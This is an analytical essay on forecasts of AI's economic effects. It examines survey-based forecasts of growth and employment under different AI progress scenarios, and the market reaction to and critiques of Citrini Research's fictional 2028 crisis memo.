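On the benchmarks, two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The errors were much less one-sided than in LEAP's long-range forecasts. But these forecasters expected unusually fast AI progress. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so a crowd with ordinary views would probably have done worse.

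A good one-year record is weak evidence of who is right on the larger question. Participants who expected such machines after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores imply for when such machines will arrive. LEAP intends to study whether its most accurate short-term forecasters differ in their long-term views, but it will need many more settled questions first.

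### Revenue, work and public opinion

The two largest proportional errors in AI Digest's survey were about society. Participants expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned and about three times as much public concern as there was.

Part of the revenue error came from another outdated starting value. The survey's $4.7 billion included an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But even starting from $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold growth that many participants expected would have given at most $19 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8 times. Participants could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of these ranges for SWE-bench but only 58% for revenue.

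LEAP's superforecasters made a similar mistake a year later. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters, however, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

By contrast, Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Forecasters therefore seem to have underestimated AI's abilities fairly consistently, at least until 2025, but they have both overestimated and underestimated its use and its place in public life. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI earned them by predicting technology, and that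 politics, the economy and culture are much harder to predict.

It can be hard to tell whether an adoption forecast was too high or too low, as LEAP's forecast of AI use at work shows. The panel expected AI to assist 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the measured figure was 5.7%, so the forecast was too low. But the panellists had started from 2% and therefore expected use to double. If the revised starting value of 4.1% is right, use grew by only about 40%, and they had overestimated how fast AI was spreading. To reach the panel's forecast of 18% by the end of 2030, use would have to grow from 5.7% by about 26% a year.

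## Economists' forecasts for 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

A forecast that AI will assist 18% of working hours in 2030 combines a guess about how good AI will be with a guess about how quickly people will adopt it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper that the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March 2026. Economists and others estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast growth, work and wealth in each case.

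The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the run-up to 2030. If AI progress was rapid, the median forecast was 3.3% a year, only 0.8 percentage points higher.

### Who answered and what they had to imagine

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The final sample has 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. For most results, Karger and colleagues combine the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts". They had contacted almost 4,900 economists and AI experts, and only about one in forty ended up in the sample. They also invited Nobel laureates and other famous economists, but only two of them are in the sample.

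These are the main features of the three scenarios for the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | AI handles half of the jobs that take a person a day | AI handles almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer is better than AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews | Fast advances in fields such as solar cells, with human assistants | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
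| Self-driving cars | Can't yet drive everywhere | Go anywhere a human driver can | Also far safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Wash up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

An ability counts in the scenarios only if AI has it reliably and costs no more than a human professional. Karger and colleagues told participants that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation or habit might keep people from using it.

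The survey also avoided the mistake in LEAP's version of this question. Respondents estimated how likely a future panel was to pick each scenario most often, so their answers are real probabilities, although of the panel's verdict rather than of the scenario itself. The other groups gave similar answers. Their average probabilities for rapid progress were 16% among AI experts, 13% among superforecasters and 18% among the public.

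### Modest medians and wide ranges

Here are the median economist's forecasts. The columns marked "rapid" assume the rapid scenario, and the others reflect everything the economist believes about AI and the economy:

| Measure (US) | Recent value | 2030 | 2030, rapid | 2050 | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, five-year average | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
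| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Wealth owned by the richest 10% | 71% | 73% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
| Workers' share of output | 55% | 54% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3% | 10% | 24% | 40% | 62% |
| Life satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. Someone who gives up looking leaves the labour force and no longer counts as unemployed, so participation can fall by seven points while unemployment reaches only 6%. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

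Karger and colleagues see historical parallels even to the rapid-progress medians for growth, participation and wealth inequality. The Forecasting Research Institute points out in its summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, that the richest tenth last owned 80% of American wealth in 1939, and that participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when fewer women had jobs. Growth of 3.5% is close to the average of the post-war boom. It would make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger than the economists otherwise expected, but it is far below the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed.

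Asked to explain their forecasts, economists most often wrote that new technologies take decades to raise productivity, as electricity and personal computers did. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some of the most optimistic participants expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles, and a few doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure after such breakthroughs.

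Karger and colleagues describe the forecasts that don't assume a scenario as close to historical trends. That is fair for growth, though the 2.5% forecast is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts they compared it with. The description is harder to defend for labour force participation, because the Congressional Budget Office, which also allows for an ageing population, projects about 62% in 2050. That is four points above the economists' median forecast and about three points above their forecast for slow AI progress, 59%.

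The forecasts of labor force participation also depend partly on how the researchers weighted the responses. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to responses from experienced and North American economists. Without those weights, the median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress is 58% instead of 55%.

The dates in the questions may also have kept the 2030 effects small. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030, so some of the AI in the scenario might not exist until after that period. A five-year average can also hide a late surge. If growth stayed at 2.4% for four years, it would have to reach 7% in the fifth to bring the average to 3.3%. The economists' forecast of 3.5% for the late 2040s suggests that few of them expected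 a lasting surge.

The groups differed more about 2050 under rapid progress:

| 2050, rapid progress | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation | 55% | 54% | 55% | 58% |
| Wealth owned by the richest 10% | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

AI experts expected faster growth than economists did, but worse outcomes for workers. Their median forecasts were 8% unemployment, a 40% share of output for workers, and earnings of $95,000 for a typical household, $5,000 less than the economists forecast.

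The economists also disagreed in ways the medians don't show. About a quarter of them expected growth of at least 5% a year by 2030 under rapid progress. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 was 47%, compared with 58% among the rest, so the overall median of 55% describes neither group well. Pooling the economists' full ranges gave about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45% in that scenario. A government that planned only for 55% would ignore an outcome in which tens of millions more people had left the workforce.

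### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

Two economists may forecast different growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. The paper's variance decomposition measures how much each kind of disagreement matters. It starts from

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

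and then divides both parts into each economist's own uncertainty and the disagreement between economists. The results for two of the forecasts are:

| Source of variation | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' own uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Economists' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
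| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variation in the forecasts comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement. The disagreement among economists is almost entirely about what a given level of AI would do to the economy.

Nearly all of the roughly 5% of variance between scenarios comes from individual economists being unsure which scenario will happen, and disagreement between economists accounts for the remaining 0.3%. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a blog post that calls the survey the best set of estimates for some time to come, quotes a summary that mistakenly attributes the whole 5% to disagreement about AI capabilities.

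The figure is small because the economists expected rapid progress to add little to growth, about one percentage point on average. The middle half of them gave rapid progress between a 7% and a 20% chance. Moving from 7% to 20% therefore raises expected growth by only 0.13 percentage points. Their growth forecasts for any one scenario typically differ by several times that amount.

The result can reverse when forecasters expect larger effects. The paper's appendix includes an example with two hypothetical forecasters. One expects 8% growth under rapid progress and gives that scenario a 40% chance, while the other expects 6% and gives it a 10% chance. Both expect growth of a little over 2% otherwise. Disagreement about which scenario will happen then makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about outcomes within a scenario only 3%. The decomposition therefore describes what the economists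 in the study believe, and it would look different for a group that expected AI to transform growth.

That helps to explain why the economist Tom Cunningham concluded the opposite in 2025, that people who forecast AI's effect on growth disagree mainly about the AI. Published estimates vary far more than the survey's medians. Daron Acemoglu calculates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Anton Korinek models an economy after AGI in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that such sceptics and optimists partly agree on the economics but make different assumptions about the AI. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* argues that no treasury or central bank can prepare properly for such a wide range of futures.

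The method probably also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics, because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios even though economists differed widely over how likely slow progress was. Merging them makes little difference for growth in 2030, since the forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. By a rough calculation, separating them would raise the share that comes from disagreement about AI from 0.3% to about 2%. People may also have interpreted "rapid progress" differently, with some picturing very capable software but clumsy robots, and others AI far beyond the scenario's minimum. The researchers read the participants' written reasons and concluded that this had a limited effect.

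The 2050 results have a bigger problem because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists can agree about AI in that year and still expect very different AI in 2045, and the decomposition counts the resulting gap between their forecasts as disagreement about economics. I would therefore be wary of the 39.7% figure for participation, but the result for growth in 2030 seems fairly safe.

In February 2026, LEAP gave a shorter version of the survey to its own panel. The median economist on that panel put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, twice the figure in the Chicago paper, but both groups forecast growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030.

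These economists mostly disagree about the second factor in the calculation, the chance that a social effect follows once the technology exists, so arguing with them about whether very capable AI arrives in 2028 or 2032 would settle little. It would be more useful to ask how fast firms will adopt it and whether people who lose their jobs will find others. The date matters much more in a disagreement between two people who both think rapid AI progress would multiply growth.

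### Adding the scenarios back together

A conditional forecast should fit with the same person's other forecasts. For averages, the law of total probability gives an exact rule:

mean growth = Σ P(scenario) × mean growth in that scenario

With the economists' average probabilities and their median growth forecasts for 2030, the sum is

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

which matches the 2.5% they forecast without assuming a scenario. For participation in 2050, the same calculation gives 57.6%, compared with a reported 58.3%. That gap doesn't prove anyone made a mistake, because the forecasts are medians and the rule holds only for means.

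The difference between means and medians can be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that rapid progress has a 14% chance and would bring growth of 30% a year, while growth otherwise centres on 2.4% with about the spread the economists gave. Mean growth is then more than 6%, but the median is about 2.7%. A median close to the historical trend is therefore compatible with almost any belief about how rapid AI progress would affect growth. To find out whether economists take the extreme case seriously, readers have to look at the conditional forecasts and the ranges. A finance ministry estimating its expected tax revenue needs the mean.

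The median of a forecast that covers all the scenarios can't be higher than the highest scenario's median or lower than the lowest. Karger and colleagues excluded answers that broke this rule, after giving the experts, but not the public, a chance to revise theirs. Their main growth results include 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public. Many people evidently find it hard to keep several conditional forecasts consistent, even on a question as familiar as economic growth.

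### Forecasts that nobody gets to check

The economists' forecasts for rapid progress got the most attention, but they are the least likely to be tested. If rapid progress has a 14% chance, there is an 86% chance that we never learn whether 3.3% was a good forecast. In a tournament that scores forecasts only when their condition comes true, an error in the slow scenario would lower a participant's score 2.8 times as much on average as an equally bad error in the rapid one, because slow progress is 2.8 times as likely. Participants would therefore have reason to spend less time on the rapid scenario. This survey paid people for their time and gave prizes for the best written reasons, but not for accuracy in any scenario, so it rewarded persuasive arguments whether or not the forecasts were right.

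Historical data can partly make up for this when the condition resembles something that has happened before, but rapid AI progress doesn't. The researchers suspect that participants stayed too close to the past growth rates shown next to each survey question. If so, the survey's design partly explains why participants forecast only a small effect from rapid AI progress.

### Why the gap between scenarios is not the effect of AI

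The paper's best-known figure is about 10 million jobs lost to AI by 2050. Participation falls by 7 points from its 2026 level in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 in the slow one. Karger and colleagues attributed the 4.2-point difference to AI, applied it to about 270 million people, and rounded the resulting 11 million down to 10 million.

In a footnote they warn that, as with LEAP's scenarios, the two worlds would probably differ in other ways too. For example, rapid progress would suggest that no war had cut off the supply of chips, and peace could affect employment by itself.

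In an invented example, AI has no effect on growth. The chance of peace is 80%, and the economy grows by 2.5% a year in peace and 1% in a major conflict. Rapid AI progress has a 50% chance in peace and a 10% chance in a conflict. A good forecaster would expect growth of 2.4% with rapid progress and 2.0% without it. Both forecasts are correct, but anyone who treated the 0.4-point gap as the benefit of AI would be wrong.

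The "lost jobs" are people who have left the labour force, and some of them may be no worse off. Someone who retires at 55 because their shares have done well counts the same as someone who has given up looking for work. The economists forecast higher household incomes under rapid progress, so the figure may include both.

### When the condition contains the answer

The wording of a scenario can decide part of the outcome in advance, as it would if economists were asked to forecast office employment assuming AI had replaced most office workers. The survey's scenarios are much better than that, but they still include some economic effects. In the slow scenario, for example, writers enjoy "a small productivity boost". More importantly, every AI ability in the scenarios has to cost no more than a human professional. Whether AI will be cheap enough to replace people is one of the main questions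 economists argue about, and this condition settles much of it before they make their forecasts.

When a scenario is vague, people fill the gaps with different assumptions. Making the scenario precise enough to prevent this usually means adding details, which makes it less likely.

### Questions about choices and earlier signs

Sarma and colleagues recommend tying forecasts to decisions. A 20% chance of some event tells a minister little about what to do, so they would ask how the chance changes under different investments or diplomatic strategies. The Chicago survey did something similar with six policies. Participants estimated what each would do to growth and participation in 2030, and then whether they supported it:

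| Policy | Effect on participation, rapid progress (median economist) | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | +1 point | 72% | 79% |
| Guaranteed government job | +2 points | 14% | 57% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | −2 points | 37% | 48% |

The economists' forecast for participation in 2030 differs by four points between the job guarantee and the basic income, almost twice the 2.2-point gap between rapid and slow AI progress. If the economists are right, a government's response could matter more for participation in 2030 than how far AI has advanced by then. The comparison favors the job guarantee, though, because giving a job to anyone who wants one raises participation almost by definition. The public's economic forecasts were close to the economists', so different expectations about AI can't explain why the share wanting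 guaranteed jobs was four times as high among the public.

Questions about policies are also hard to score. Governments tend to introduce a basic income or a jobs programme when things are going badly, so results under the policy would also reflect the crisis that led to it. Participants were therefore told to ignore the circumstances in which a government might adopt each policy. Their forecasts are thus of the policy's own effect, which nobody can observe directly. The economists gave both the job guarantee and the basic income less than a 1% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026.

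Where a similar policy exists, researchers can measure its effect instead. In a study cited by Karger and colleagues, an American programme for workers displaced by trade shortened unemployment by more than three months and raised total earnings by over $18,000. Such evidence is probably a better guide to mild disruption than to the rapid scenario, in which several economists doubted that retraining could keep up.

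Another remedy, suggested by Sarma and colleagues, is to agree in advance on early signs that should make planners reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. For policies on work, they suggest responding to measured effects in the labour market. The survey also included questions that could be checked early, such as unemployment in March 2026, economic growth during 2026 and the revenue of the leading AI company at the end of that year. Checking these forecasts can show who predicts the near future well, but not who understands an economy with far more capable AI than today's.

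Early signs can also be ambiguous. One American study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but the decline was not strongly linked to firms' adoption of AI, so something else may have caused it. A planner using youth employment as a trigger would have had to decide which study to believe.

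There is little evidence yet that any of these remedies makes conditional forecasts more accurate, and Sarma and colleagues note that governments have seldom made much use of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the groups' predictions with what happens, including whether AI experts or economists predicted the 2030 economy more accurately, but this will test the forecasts for at most one of the three scenarios.

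## The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis: a dated story that moved share prices

The economists in the Chicago survey expected unemployment of only about 6% in 2030 even if AI progressed rapidly. In February 2026, the month the survey closed, a small firm called Citrini Research published a story in which American unemployment reaches 10.2% by June 2028. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as a memo to investors, dated 30 June 2028, that looks back on a financial crisis caused by AI's success. It appeared on Sunday 22 February, and the next day several of the companies it named lost between 5% and 9% of their market value.

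The memo's introduction calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and gives no probability. James van Geelen, who founded Citrini Research, is a former paramedic with no analyst credentials, according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street's latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, suggested the memo's question of what happens if AI optimists are right and that turns out to be bad for the economy. Their answer is least convincing on spending, because the wages that workers lose don't simply vanish.

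### From coding tools to mortgages

The story starts from a real development, the sharp improvement in AI coding tools in late 2025. In the memo, a competent developer using these tools can copy much of a business software product in weeks, so customers either build their own or get a discount by threatening to. Software companies lose revenue, cut staff and spend the savings on AI. Many of these companies charge per user, so layoffs at their customers reduce sales further.

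By early 2027 AI agents also shop for people. They compare every delivery app, switch insurers each year and avoid card fees, which hurts any business that profits from customers' laziness. Laid-off professionals take worse jobs and push down wages in those jobs too. One product manager goes from $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. People who still have good jobs start saving in case they are next. This is part of what Citrini Research calls "a feedback loop with no natural brake", in which companies then sell less, buy more AI to protect their margins, and lay off more people.

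The second half of the chain is financial. Private credit funds, which lend to companies in place of banks, have lent heavily to software firms, assuming that the firms' customers would keep renewing. When those firms default, the losses reach life insurers owned by the asset managers that run the funds, and through them ordinary people's retirement savings. The chain ends in the $13 trillion mortgage market, where borrowers with excellent credit records no longer earn what they did when they took out their loans.

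| Date in the memo | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | S&P 500 near 8,000 and Nasdaq above 30,000; job openings fall below 5.5 million |
| April 2027 | Moody's downgrades $18 billion of software companies' debt |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The US is in recession |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New unemployment claims reach 487,000 |
| September 2027 | The software company Zendesk breaches the terms of a $5 billion loan |
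| November 2027 | Stock market crash |
| June 2028 | Unemployment at 10.2%; S&P 500 down 38% from its peak; San Francisco house prices down 11% in a year |

Many of these events come with invented headlines credited to Bloomberg, Reuters or the *Financial Times*. Citrini Research published no model from which a reader could derive the dates, whereas *AI 2027* came with one.

### What happened on the Monday

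On 23 February the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.0%, and the Nasdaq composite fell 1.1%. The Associated Press's closing report, *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), blamed Donald Trump's increase in new tariffs from 10% to 15% and continued selling of companies that AI might undercut. It did not mention the memo. The *Wall Street Journal* blamed the memo directly, according to a LessWrong thread also titled *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

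The falls in individual shares are more informative than the index. These come from Choe, the LessWrong thread and Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*:

| Company | Change | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard (payments) | −5.8% | |
| DoorDash (food delivery) | −6.6% | |
| American Express (payments) | −7.2% | |
| Capital One (cards and banking) | −8.8% | |
| KKR (private equity and credit) | −8.9% | Blue Owl, another lender, had restricted withdrawals |
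| CrowdStrike (computer security) | −9.8% | Anthropic had released a tool that finds security flaws |
| IBM | −13.1% | Anthropic's Claude could modernise programs in COBOL, an old language |

The two largest falls had their own explanations, so the card companies' falls are better evidence that the memo mattered. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) contains an event study of 31 companies around those days. It assumes that cheaper COBOL modernisation hurts firms that maintain old systems but may help the banks, insurers and payment companies that run on them. If so, the COBOL news can explain IBM's fall but not American Express's. Tariffs don't particularly affect card companies either, whereas the memo named American Express as the hardest hit of them.

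Even so, the market was already nervous when the memo appeared. Ten days earlier, on 12 February, the S&P 500 had dropped 1.6% on similar fears (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). Van Geelen himself thought the memo had set off investors who were already worried. On the Monday, the S&P 500 opened flat and rose briefly, although the memo had been online since the day before, according to Sosnick (2026) of the broker Interactive Brokers. The memo probably explains most of the unusual fall in DoorDash and the card companies, and an unknown part of the fall in the index. Literary Hub's *This week, the stock market lost $200 billion over a short story* therefore probably overstates the memo's effect.

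The fall also doesn't show that investors believed the story. In the memo, the S&P 500 ends up at about 4,960, which was 28% below its level on the Friday before publication. If the price of the index reflects the average of the outcomes investors expect, weighted by probability, then

fall in the index = rise in the scenario's probability × loss in the scenario

A 1.0% fall divided by a 28% loss gives about 0.04. So even if the memo caused the entire fall, investors only had to raise their estimate of the probability of its outcome by about four percentage points. This calculation ignores interest and the extra return people demand for taking risks, but it shows how a story most readers consider very unlikely can still move prices.

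The writer Noah Smith found it odd that the memo moved share prices at all. In his Noahpinion post *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, he asked whether the analysts who follow Visa and Mastercard had really never considered AI disruption until a blogger described it. Some surely had, but traders who learn nothing about AI from a viral post may still sell because they expect others to.

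### Citadel's reply

Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Flight pointed out that unemployment was 4.28%, job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and the share of people using generative AI at work every day was fairly stable. Flight also argued that even if AI could improve itself, its adoption would not necessarily speed up in the same way. New technologies usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the easy uses run out. Replacing office workers would also take far more computing power, and rising demand would push up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks.

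These points make the memo's timetable look too fast, but job postings from early 2026 are weak evidence about layoffs in 2027. In *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), an interview on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, van Geelen replied that the new postings were for AI engineers, which he saw as a sign of workers being replaced. The limit on computing power also matters less if AI keeps getting cheaper to run, as the memo assumes.

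Flight's other arguments apply even if AI spreads quickly. Cheaper production should lower prices or raise profits. Lower prices leave customers with money for other things, and people tend to find new things to want. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour working week by the early twenty-first century. He was right that productivity would soar, but people mostly chose to consume more rather than work less. Governments would also probably respond to mass layoffs with taxes, spending and regulation.

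Academic economists also criticized the memo. Brad DeLong, in a comment quoted by the journalist Josh Barro, complained that the memo did not explain why productivity gains that raise most people's real incomes would make consumption collapse. Tyler Cowen wrote that very little of it rested on sound macroeconomics.

The memo's strongest point is that Keynes's workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't yet do. Citrini Research argues that AI will also be able to do many of the new jobs. If that is right, two centuries of reassuring history are a poor guide. Neither side had evidence that could settle this in February 2026.

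Falling prices also help some people more than others. A mortgage stays the same size when prices and wages fall, so it gets harder to repay. One LessWrong commenter thought that anyone with savings would be comfortable, but another worried about widespread defaults if the government did too little to stop prices falling. The Federal Reserve and Congress could send people money, as Congress did in the pandemic, but they might not do so in time. In the memo, the government is only starting to consider proposals in June 2028, with unemployment already above 10% and a presidential election five months away. Such a delay is possible, but it is a big assumption to leave unexplained.

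### Where the lost wages go

The memo's own figures can be used to test the spiral it describes. A company cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million a year. Half of that goes to AI suppliers, who pay for chips, electricity, buildings and their own staff. The other half goes to the company's owners as profit or to its customers as lower prices.

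Suppose that the workers would have spent 90% of the lost wages, the AI suppliers spend everything they receive, and the owners keep the rest as profit but spend only 20% of it. In millions of dollars, the loss of demand is

27 − (15 + 3) = 9

So $30 million of lost wages removes $9 million of demand, or 30 cents for each dollar. If the company instead passes its savings on to customers, and they spend 80% of what they save, the new spending becomes $15 million plus $12 million, and demand doesn't fall at all. Some of the money would go abroad, since many of the chips come from Taiwan, whose economy booms in the memo. American demand could then fall further while demand elsewhere rises.

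The same figures show when the loop has a brake. If companies respond to each dollar of lost sales by cutting another dollar of wages, the first $9 million leads to a further $2.7 million, then $0.8 million, and so on:

9 + 2.7 + 0.81 + … = 9 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 13

That loss is painful, but it ends. The spiral would continue indefinitely on its own only if companies cut more than $3.33 of wages for every dollar of lost sales. AI could also keep improving and cause new layoffs each quarter regardless of sales, as it does in the memo. But then the depth of the crisis would depend mainly on how fast AI replaces people, and the spending loop would make it only somewhat worse.

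The memo also seems to exaggerate how much spending each layoff removes. It attributes 75% of discretionary spending to white-collar workers, then claims that a 2% fall in their employment cuts that spending by 3 to 4%. If 2% of them stopped all discretionary spending, the direct loss would be 2% of 75%, or 1.5%. The rest has to come from layoffs concentrated among the highest earners, or from cutbacks by people who still have jobs. Fear of losing a job can cause such cutbacks, but any estimate of their size is a guess.

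Flight's simpler objection was that output can't rise while total demand collapses, because everything an economy produces is counted in the national accounts as consumption, investment, government spending or exports. This is a good argument against what the memo calls "Ghost GDP", output that never circulates through the real economy. It doesn't rule out the memo's 2027 recession, in which output falls too. If people try to save more than businesses want to invest, production drops until saving and investment match, and the accounts still balance throughout the fall.

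Workers could also do badly without a crash. In parts of the 18th and 19th centuries, British output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named the Engels' pause. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that Allen believes the United States and Britain have been in another such pause since the early 1970s. In a modern version, AI companies and shareholders would keep total spending up while many office workers got poorer, which would matter more to most households than whether the S&P 500 fell by 38%.

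### The first dates come due

The memo's first big date was October 2026, when the Nasdaq was supposed to be above 30,000. The index stood at about 22,900 just before the memo came out, so this required a rise of 31% in about eight months. The index peaked well below 30,000.

The labour market looks calmer than the one in the memo. GZERO Media's *Unemployment on the up* (2026) reported that unemployment rose in the last jobs report before the midterm elections, but the November 2026 rate of 4.0% was lower than when the memo came out. In July, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quoted Anthropic's Peter McCrory as seeing no significant effect of AI on American employment. The closest match to the memo is in *Quarterly Economic Update* (Long, 2026), which reported that the economy was relying more on AI investment than on consumers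 early in the year.

Low unemployment this early is only weak evidence against the memo. In its scenario, layoffs begin in early 2026, but the headline unemployment rate "did not blow out" that year. Most of the damage comes in 2027, so the figures for late 2027 will be a much better test. A reader might give the scenario a 12.5% chance, and think unemployment has an 80% chance of staying low through 2026 if the scenario is under way and a 95% chance if it isn't. If unemployment does stay low, her estimate should only drop to about 11%.

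The memo gave no such starting probability, so it can't be scored as wrong for missing one of its waypoints. Less than a week later, Van Geelen told Odd Lots that he put the scenario's probability at 10 to 15%. That still leaves open what would count as the scenario happening. A prediction market described in Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* set its own rule that at least three of five economic conditions must occur before July 2028. These include unemployment over 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. An ordinary financial crisis could produce both with little contribution from AI, so even a "yes" would be weak evidence for the memo's mechanism.

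### What the date and the label did

Speed matters to the memo's argument mainly because of debt. Zendesk's loan dates from 2022, and most American mortgages run for thirty years. If AI took over the same jobs gradually over three decades, borrowers would have time to repay most existing loans, and lenders could charge more for new ones. The financial crisis happens only if AI cuts incomes within a few years, after people have borrowed but before they can repay. The same events starting in 2031 instead of 2026 would do similar damage, so the argument depends much more on the length of the lag than on the date.

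The exact dates made the memo easier for investors to act on but added little to its argument. Many investors already plan as far ahead as June 2028, when the memo's crisis occurs, and a trader who reads its headline about Mastercard's results on 29 April 2027 has a specific share to sell. Such detail also makes the story seem better researched than it is. Van Geelen later regretted naming individual companies.

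The disclaimer did little to limit this. Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened thousands of Americans despite occasional announcements that it was a drama. The comparison is a bit unfair to investors, who knew the story was set in the future, whereas some of Welles's listeners thought the Martians had landed. Investors could take the disclaimer seriously and still sell, because a share is worth less if a bad outcome becomes even slightly more likely.

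Professional investors can also use a scenario without treating it as a forecast. The asset manager Aberdeen Investments added a case called "AI eats all the jobs" to its scenarios, borrowing the idea but trying to make the economics more coherent. It already had a scenario in which AI spending collapses, to which it gave a 15% probability. The two together at least remind clients that AI could disappoint investors as well as replace workers.

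Van Geelen seems to have meant the label "not a prediction" sincerely. His own model portfolio was not set up for the crisis, according to Oninvest's *Alchemist who earned 200*, and Citrini (2026), in *Macro Memo*, was still optimistic about the American economy and shares in June. But readers of the February memo could not know how likely he thought the story was. His estimate of 10 to 15% would have been more informative than the label, which is equally true of a scenario with a 1% chance and one with a 40% chance.

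## AI as Normal Technology: why a milestone's date may say little about society

The financial crisis Citrini describes happens only if AI replaces people within a few years of becoming able to do so. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect effects on that scale to take decades. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, and it became the best-known rival to that forecast.

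Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they think it could eventually change what most people do at work. But they expect this to happen gradually, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work, however fast the technology improves. If they are right, someone who knew the exact date of AGI would still know little about how people were living five years later.

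### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into four stages, one more than the capability, deployment and society sequence used so far. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, which may require new kinds of organisation or new laws. In a World Bank conference talk, Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, gave each stage an example, a way to measure it and some limits on its speed:

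| Stage | Example | Measured by | Slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Products that work in tests but aren't reliable |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Diffusion | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

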